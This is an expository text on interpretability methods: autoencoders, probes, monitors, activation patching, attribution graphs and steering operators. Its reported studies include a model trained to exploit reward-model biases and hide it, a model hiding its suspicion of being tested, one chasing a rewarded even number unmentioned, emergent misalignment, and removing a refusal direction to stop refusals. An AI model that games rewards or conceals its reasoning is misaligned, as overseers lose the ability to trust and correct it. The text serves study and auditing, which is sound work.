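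A dictionary may also have no feature for the relevant concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to hide this. One such bias favored recipes with chocolate. The autoencoder's dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents find the cause. The autoencoder had learned from general text, in which the planted idea did not occur.

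A plain probe is often the better choice for detecting a property that is already known. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, discusses why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts at lie detection with feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods. Neither source gives measurements, but these results are unsurprising. A classifier on SAE features can use only what the autoencoder kept, while a probe on $h$ can also use the remainder $h - \hat{h}$ and is trained directly to detect the property.

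### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a decoder whose output is a few short paragraphs. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close. Their score is the fraction of variance explained,

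$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable, and without any preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

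The best argument for NLAs is that they helped find a bug nobody would have thought to train a probe for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

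The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the theme of a text hold up, compared with 28% of claims about people or things in it and 24% of claims about details. These rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check, whereas the more interesting claims, about what the model is "thinking", have no known answers to check against.

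In an experiment described in the same post, an NLA trained in the normal way for Qwen2.5-7B reached a reconstruction score of 0.70. Another NLA, trained after Claude was asked to make the initial summaries false, reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. So the score hardly distinguishes an NLA whose statements about the text are right from one whose statements are nearly all wrong. One likely explanation is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words carry much of the information. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, scored 0.67. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's statements were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and Anthropic's NLA is clearly more accurate,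 but its reconstruction score is lower (0.61).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs over several tokens. They also tested one kind of unverifiable claim indirectly. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. On 7 of those 10, the suspicion never appeared in the model's output. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of such descriptions or left it unchanged. This is decent evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, but it doesn't show that any given percentage is right.

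An NLA also needs a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to use one on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. It makes sense to use an NLA to form a hypothesis, then test it with a stricter method that needs less compute.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. The usual example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard account, in which researchers looked for a common idea such as sleekness, found none, and concluded that the network had packed two unrelated things into one neuron. This is called superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has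 neurons by letting them overlap.

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that reading, withdrew it in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it the other way. A neuron in a language model can go positive or negative, and each side is called a "neuron pole". In extracts published in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

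According to Cammarata, neurons look messy because they grow offshoots. One that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

If he is right, it is very good news for anyone who builds readers, because using the model's own neurons avoids both training a second network and reconstruction error. Work by Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, supports this view by finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an SAE. But sparsity means only that few units matter at once, and a person may still be unable to say what those units stand for.

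Reactions were mixed. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it perhaps a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK, and thought Cammarata too readily counts neurons as having a single meaning. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, was excited but acknowledged that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

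Nanda's complaint about definitions seems justified. It is unclear, for example, whether "do it yourself" and "iy" count as the same meaning. Someone determined to find a single theme in the examples that most activate a neuron will often find one. Counting poles also raises the total, because a neuron with unrelated roles when positive and negative counts as two clean poles. The proper test of a label is whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs. The V-shape reading does fairly well on this test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face.

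The headline comparison overstates the progress. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the 90% figure comes from a different model and uses a different standard, so Mowshowitz is right to object to treating the two as one jump. A fairer figure is that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty is about what counts as "one main meaning".

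Even if each neuron stood for one thing and had an accurate label, it would not follow that each thing has its own neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the same image model that contains the cat-and-car neuron, and found curve detectors that were not apparent from any single neuron. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda raises the same concern with the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

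Neurons can be hard to read even without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can lie in directions at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. If a network with two neurons stores one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), the two directions don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

The claim is about neurons, which the residual stream doesn't have. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect a single tool to be best for every part of a model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLPs are fairly sparse and already tractable, but he wants different tools for attention and for the residual stream. There, a concept such as "rabbit" may take up several dimensions, with the ears represented in one place and the face in another.

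### Present, used and correctly named

In Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who directs NDIF, makes the same distinction as Lee and colleagues between the information a network contains and the information it uses. When a reading has a name, it also matters whether the name is right. A probe can detect perfectly what is present without giving any evidence about whether the network uses it or whether the name is right.

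Suppose an activation vector has just two numbers. The first is 3 when the prompt sets up a role-play and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the model is going to lie and 0 otherwise, and later layers use only this second number to compute the answer. To build a lie detector, a researcher collects lies by asking the model to play a con man. All the lies in the data have activations (3, 1), and all the honest answers have (0, 0). The difference between the averages is $w = (3, 1)$, so lies score 10 and honest answers score 0. With a threshold of 5, the probe is 100% accurate on the training data and on any new data collected the same way.

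The detector fails on other prompts. An honest answer in a role-play has activations (3, 0) and scores 9, so the detector flags it as a lie. A lie outside a role-play has activations (0, 1) and scores only 1, so the detector misses it. The activations do contain information about lying, but the label "lie detector" is wrong because nine tenths of the score comes from the role-play component, which the model doesn't use to decide whether to lie.

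Testing on honest role-plays and on lies told outside role-plays would show that the label is wrong, but more data of the same kind would not. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Even then, a claim that a model uses a representation needs to specify what the model uses it for. Dehaene and colleagues describe a case in which Claude reads a Spanish passage while the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage is in, Claude answers French, and when asked for the country's old currency, it answers the franc. But when it continues the passage, it writes in Spanish. The model uses that representation to answer questions about the language, but not to write in it.

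Labels can also mislead in real audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers conclude that the model had already worked out 491 and was registering the mismatch. A separate analysis of the computation supports the claim that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A monitor that passed on the word "deception" would have wrongly flagged this correct answer as a sign of scheming.

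### A monitor at work

According to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, already runs an interpretability-based detector on live traffic. It checks each token for personal data, to avoid passing on private information.

How much a flag from such a monitor is worth depends on how common the thing it looks for is, as another invented example shows. Suppose that probes watch customers' sessions with a model, catch 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 9% of the safe ones. If 1% of sessions are bad, then

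$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 0.096$$

Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are bad, and the probes catch 95 of them. They also flag 891 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about one flag in ten is right, so a company that cut off every flagged customer would mostly cut off innocent ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to just under 1% for half the flags to be right at this base rate. If 10% of sessions were bad, more than half the flags from the same probes would be right.

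The probes are much better as a filter. Only five of the 9,014 sessions they let through are bad, or about one in 1,800. The operator can send just the 986 flagged sessions to a second language model, which costs more because it has to read the whole session again. If the probes cost 3 cents a session and the second model costs 15, checking 10,000 sessions this way costs about $450, compared with $1,500 for running the second model on all of them. The two-stage check still misses the five bad sessions that the probes let through, and any mistakes the second model makes add to its errors.

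## Using interventions to find the cause of a fault

A monitor can flag a lie or a leaked address, but the flag doesn't show what in the network produced it. Finding the cause takes interventions, and the work resembles ordinary debugging:

1. Reproduce the fault. Fix the prompt and the model version, and count how often the fault occurs.
2. Choose a contrasting input, as similar as possible, on which the model behaves well.
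3. Change one part of the activations in the faulty run, often by copying it from the good run.
4. Measure the result with a score chosen beforehand, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
5. Narrow the search from a block of layers to one layer, one token, and one attention head or feature.
6. Confirm the finding on prompts that played no part in the search.

An intervention changes one intermediate result while keeping the prompt and weights fixed. Rewording the prompt can show which words trigger a fault, but changing a word alters many activations, so it can't show which of them mattered. Retraining on better data can remove a fault, but it changes many weights and may leave the cause unknown.

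Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt it always gave an odd one, so varying the prompt was enough to identify the text responsible. To test whether the model was acting on the information about rewards, they took a natural language autoencoder's description of one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference between them at a single token of the system prompt. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. Writing a penalty into the prompt would have been an easier way to test whether the sign of the reward matters, but it would not have shown where in the network the information was.

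### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another input. If the fault disappears, the component was necessary for the fault in that run, at least under the chosen type of replacement.

*Activation patching* copies a value from one chosen run into another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". They replace the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Louvre" with the same layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum". This changes the answer from Paris to Rome, even though they leave the activations at the earlier tokens of "Louvre" unchanged.

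Whether the answer changes is a coarse measure. A finer one is the score $s$, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", from which researchers calculate a normalised effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean run (here, the Colosseum run) supplies the activation, and the corrupted run (the Louvre run) receives it. Suppose the clean run scores 6, the corrupted run scores −4 and the patched run scores 3.5. The effect is (3.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.75, so the patch transferred three quarters of the difference. A patch elsewhere that gave −1.5 would have an effect of 0.25, but the model would still answer Paris, so someone who looked only at the answer would miss the effect. If the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, the denominator is tiny and noise can look like a large effect.

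To narrow the search, a researcher repeats the patch for every layer and token. The results at both ends of the network are known in advance. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only in the name, so patching the whole name there is the same as changing it in the prompt (if both names have the same number of tokens) and has an effect of 1. After the last layer, only the final token is used for the prediction, so patching it there also has an effect of 1. The interesting results are in the layers between, where the effect moves from the name to the final token. The Louvre result suggests that by layer 5 the last piece of the name carries enough information to identify the landmark, though layer 5 is not necessarily the best place to edit the fact.

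Patching in only one direction can mislead. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to cause a fault. Copying one head's output from the good run into the faulty run changes nothing, because the other head still causes the fault. Copying one head's output from the faulty run into the good run does cause it. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of how models that read both images and text judge safety, therefore patches both ways. It also varies the strength $\epsilon$ from a quarter to a full replacement:

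$$\tilde a = (1-\epsilon)\,a_{\text{unsafe}} + \epsilon\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

### Estimating many patches at once

A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens allow 640 patches of this kind, which is manageable at one run each. Testing each of two million sparse-autoencoder features in this way is not. *Attribution patching* instead estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient of the score:

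$$\Delta s \approx \nabla_a s \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradient for every place in the network. Its estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the old and new values of an activation. Suppose the score is the sigmoid of an activation whose value is 6. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.015, which is more than thirty times too small. The method is therefore best used to make a shortlist for real interventions.

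### Attribution graphs

Patching finds places that matter but doesn't show how they connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas experiment. The method replaces the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With this replacement, an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

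Half is too low for explaining one particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add back the transcoder's error and freeze the attention shares and rescaling factors at their values from the real run. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier parts.

An *attribution graph* displays these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the value

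$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

so a feature with strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained. Someone then groups similar features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with a language model, though so far only on one model and a limited set of tasks.

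The graph describes the substitute model, so what it shows needs to be tested in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. In a broader test, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features. A change had fairly similar effects in the substitute and real models one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers.

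Anyone can now try this on small open models with the *circuit-tracer* library, which builds and displays the graphs and sets features to chosen values to check them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. Each graph for FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes on an A100 GPU, and the median rank correlation with real ablations was 0.64.

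Freezing attention leaves a large gap in what the graph explains. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention went there, which is the main step to explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

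A graph can also contain too many error nodes to show the cause. For a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even if their inactivity is the cause. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and a hallucination may occur because those features stayed off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

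### Faults traced in practice

Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, demonstrated a confidentiality failure on Goodfire's platform, Ember. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. He selected the word "confidential" in the conversation and saw features for professionalism and sensitive information, among others. After he raised the sensitive-information feature by about 60%, the model refused to give the address.

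The demonstration showed one refusal after the feature was raised, but this doesn't establish that a weak feature caused the leak, just as a painkiller can stop a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. To show that the feature had been too weak, Bissell would have needed a similar conversation in which the feature was stronger and the model did not reveal the secret. He would also have needed to test other secrets, a random feature raised by a comparable amount, and harmless questions to check that the model hadn't begun to refuse everything. Goodfire withdrew this interface in February 2026.

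OpenAI has better evidence for its cases. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) examined a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on inaccurate health advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair from the same model and prompt, and used attribution to find the 100 features that most favoured the bad answers over the good ones. They then suppressed these features in the faulty model and, separately, strengthened them in a healthy one, using GPT-5 to grade the answers. Many of the features changed behaviour in the expected direction.

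They repeated this with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it in a healthy model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political writing and makes the model's answers aggressive. These results don't prove that the feature originally caused either fault, and a grader would probably mark incendiary text as misaligned whatever its source. The suppression tests in the faulty models are more convincing evidence of the original cause.

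OpenAI had earlier compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice and found a "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had weakened most and linked several causally to good behaviour. Someone looking only for features that had strengthened would have missed this part of the fault.

In the case of Opus 4.6 and the rigged calculator, the supporting evidence came from an attribution graph of a single transcript. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the sum. When it produced the answer, the model attended to both its own result and the calculator's, but more strongly to its own.

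None of these investigations measured whether working inside the network finds causes faster than working from outside. Bissell described the frustration of editing prompts by trial and error but ran no comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method did better than using random features or features chosen by activation difference, but all three approaches require internal access. OpenAI found that reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, which needs no access to activations, was also useful, though other models don't write one.

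The closest thing to a direct comparison of methods is a test in which AI agents searched for a fault planted in Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural language autoencoder beat the baselines. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at only 12 to 15%, though that is four to five times the baselines' rate.

### False leads

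A patch can combine activations that never occur together in an ordinary run, and later layers may respond in ways they otherwise never would. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, tries to catch this. It records a component's normal activations, calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far a patched vector lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

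By default, the library flags any distance above 2, which is far too low a cutoff for a wide layer. A typical unpatched vector of 4,096 normally distributed numbers has a distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Setting the cutoff using clean activations that were not used to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is safer. The library also labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, but a real cause would also have a large effect. The label is therefore a reason to repeat the test with a gentler patch.

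Models can also compensate for a missing part, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that most help it choose the right name. Patching each head with its output from a corrupted prompt lowered the score, but replacing all three heads' outputs with averages raised it slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads may have taken over, or the averages may have been a milder replacement. In either case, an ablation that has little effect doesn't rule out a component as the cause of a fault. *Path patching* can help because it follows the effect of one component on another while holding the other attention heads at their original outputs, so they can't compensate.

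The choice of prompts to compare determines which components a search can find. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same list of permitted answers. A component that recognises questions about capitals would have much the same activation in both runs, so patching it would do almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Comparing the Rome prompt with a question about rivers might reveal that component, but the two runs would also differ in many irrelevant ways.

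Where a researcher takes a reading also matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores from a probe on the final token with the effects attributed to ablating single features. Some features had an effect even though the probe score for them indicated none, almost always because they were active only on earlier tokens. When the two measures agreed on the direction of an effect, the probe typically overstated its size by a factor of about 7.5 to 11.

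### Controls

A model's own answers may not reveal what went wrong inside it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model answered better than chance. Linear probes on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where he tested them, so those activations contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

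Ferrara's controls are a good pattern for debugging too. Each test item has three control runs: an unmodified baseline, a *sham* that goes through the whole procedure without altering anything, and a run that adds a random direction, scaled to disturb the model's output as much as the real intervention does. Matching only the length of the vector isn't enough, because most random directions in a large space have little effect on the model. The real intervention would then look special merely because it disturbed the output more.

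Suppose a model leaks a secret in 40 of 100 conversations, both normally and under the sham intervention. Suppressing a suspected feature reduces this to 10, while suppressing a random direction with matched impact reduces it to 28. The feature accounts for 18 of the 30 prevented leaks, and general disruption could account for the other 12. The experimenter should match impact using a measure other than leaks, such as the shift in next-token probabilities on unrelated text, because matching on leaks would make the two results equal by design. Matching is difficult, and Ferrara achieved it properly in only one of eight models, overshooting in a second and using random vectors of a fixed length in the other six.

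He also checked that his test could succeed, by training a model to report such changes. The test used directions absent from the model's training, and the model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams. Someone debugging a model can check a method the same way, by planting a known fault and seeing whether the method finds it.

Even with these controls, testing many patches will produce some false positives. If 640 patches have no effect and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, about 32 will. The confirming test should therefore use new prompts, with the patch location and the score fixed in advance.

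## Changing activations while the model runs

A debugging patch copies activations from another run. A program that steers a model usually has no other run to copy from, so it must calculate each new activation from the old one. The formula it uses is called an *operator*. Two operators can produce the same activation for one input but different activations for another.

### Adding, setting and removing

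Suppose an activation vector has just two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the direction for some concept is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The direction has length 1, so the dot product gives the component of $h$ along it:

$$v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

The most common operator adds a multiple of the direction $v$. Adding $3v$ gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the component from 2 to 5. Another operator sets the component to a fixed value, whatever it was before. Setting it to 5 also gives (3.8, 3.4), so the two operators have the same effect on this input.

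The activation $h = (-1, 0.5)$ has a component of −0.2 along $v$. Adding $3v$ gives (0.8, 2.9), with a component of only 2.8, while setting the component to 5 gives (2.12, 4.66). Addition preserves the differences between activations along $v$, which setting the component erases. Addition is therefore less disruptive if the model uses those differences, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept reaches a particular strength.

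| Operator | Formula | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (−1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $3v$ | $h + 3v$ | (3.8, 3.4) | (0.8, 2.9) |
| Set the component to 5 | $h + (5 - v\cdot h)\,v$ | (3.8, 3.4) | (2.12, 4.66) |
| Remove the component | $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$ | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.88, 0.66) |
| Raise it to at least 1 | $h + \max(0,\, 1 - v\cdot h)\,v$ | (2, 1) | (−0.28, 1.46) |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a direction to a model's activations to make it refuse requests, and removes the direction to stop it refusing. Removal, also called projection or directional ablation, sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, which makes sense only if zero is a neutral value. If the component lies between 4 and 6 on ordinary prompts and near 9 on harmful ones, removal gives it a value that later layers never normally receive. Setting it to 5 would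 be safer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

The operator in the last row acts only on activations that fall below a minimum. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call it *activation capping* in *The Assistant Axis*. They apply it along a direction that separates the model's usual role as a helpful assistant from characters such as a ghost or a bard, to keep the model in the assistant role.

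Addition also changes the length of the vector, from about 2.2 to 5.1 in the first example. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so in this example everything at right angles to $v$ reaches the next layer at about 44% of its former strength. A strong steering vector can weaken the rest of the stream so much that it has little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the activation, which leaves its length unchanged.

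### Neurons, features and learned changes

A program can also multiply the value $a_i$ of a single neuron by a factor $s$. If the neuron's row in $W_{\text{out}}$ is $w_i$, this changes the residual stream by $(s-1)\,a_i w_i$. A factor of 0 switches the neuron off and a factor of 2 doubles its contribution. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose value is zero, so the edit that made Llama continue "The truth is the" with "lie" had to set its three neurons to 5 rather than multiply them.

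Changing a few neurons and adding a direction to the activations can have very different effects, even when both relate to the same concept. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes and rarely calls one unsafe. He found neurons that the model needed to recognise fear in unrelated pictures, but those neurons did not affect its building assessments. Adding a fear direction increased the number of unsafe buildings it flagged from 10 to 28 of the 37 in the test set, while random and happiness directions of the same length had no significant effect. The fear direction made the model more likely to call buildings unsafe, but no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

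Changing one feature of a sparse autoencoder takes more care, because the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ differs from the real activation $h$. A naive program encodes $h$, changes the feature's strength from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, decodes the result and puts it into the model. This discards the reconstruction error, so the model's behaviour can change even when $f_i' = f_i$. The remedy is to add the error back. The decoder is linear, so almost everything cancels:

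$$h' = \hat{h}' + (h - \hat{h}) = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's column in the decoder. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.8, 1.1) and the feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 0.5. Raising the strength to 2.5 the naive way gives (3.0, 2.7). With the error added back, the result is (3.2, 2.6), which is exactly $h + 2v$.

The most general of these operators learns what to write from examples. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a small function that edits activations. Its main version, LoReFT, computes

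$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. $Rh$ gives the current components along those directions, $Wh + b$ gives the desired ones, and $R^\top$ writes the difference back, so $h$ changes only along those directions. With a single direction $v$, the simpler operators are special cases. If $W = 0$ and $b = 5$, LoReFT sets the component along $v$ to 5, and if $W = R$ and $b = 3$, it adds $3v$. Training can also produce an edit between these two, where the target depends on the input.

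Training works as in LoRA, except that it changes only $R$, $W$ and $b$. At $r = 4$, these contain about 33,000 numbers for each edited layer of a model with 4,096 numbers per token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts 4,097 for a single steering vector with a trained strength. *ReFT* also describes DiReFT, a version that needs less computation because it drops the subtraction of $Rh$ and the requirement that the rows of $R$ be at right angles. DiReFT is essentially LoRA applied to activations.

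### Where directions come from

The simplest way to get the vector is to take a difference of means, as with the cat direction described earlier. An early method used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs, because any unrelated difference between the two prompts in a pair also ends up in the vector. Averaging over varied pairs cancels most of these differences.

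Producing the examples may take a lot of work even though the subtraction is trivial. To find their assistant direction, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 characters and generated 1,200 answers per character. They used a second language model to check whether each answer was in character. They then subtracted the average activation over the fully played characters from the average activation for the model's ordinary answers.

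A probe's weight vector can also serve as a direction, but a probe that detects a concept well can still steer the model poorly. Adding the weights of the invented lie detector, (3, 1), would push the model three times as hard towards role-play as towards lying. Sparse-autoencoder features provide ready-made directions, but their labels may be wrong.

Gradient training can also find the direction, by optimizing a vector to make the desired outputs likely. The resulting vector may not be interpretable. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions learned by ReFT and LoRA steered well but were only slightly better than random directions at detecting concepts. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a separate network to produce a vector from a written steering prompt, so a new vector doesn't have to be trained for each concept.

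### The Recursive Feature Machine study

The best-known recent method for finding directions is the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin applied it to language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published on 19 February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts and fondness for particular places. For example, the researchers find the "conspiracy theorist" direction from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

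An RFM starts as an ordinary predictor $f$, which estimates from an activation vector whether the concept is present. At each example $h_i$, the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ points in the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. The RFM collects these gradients in one matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

It then refits the predictor, giving more weight to differences along the directions that matter in $M$, and recalculates $M$. After a few rounds, the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction that the gradients share most strongly, becomes the steering direction. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which way along it leads towards the concept. To steer, the program adds each layer's vector to every token's activations at that layer.

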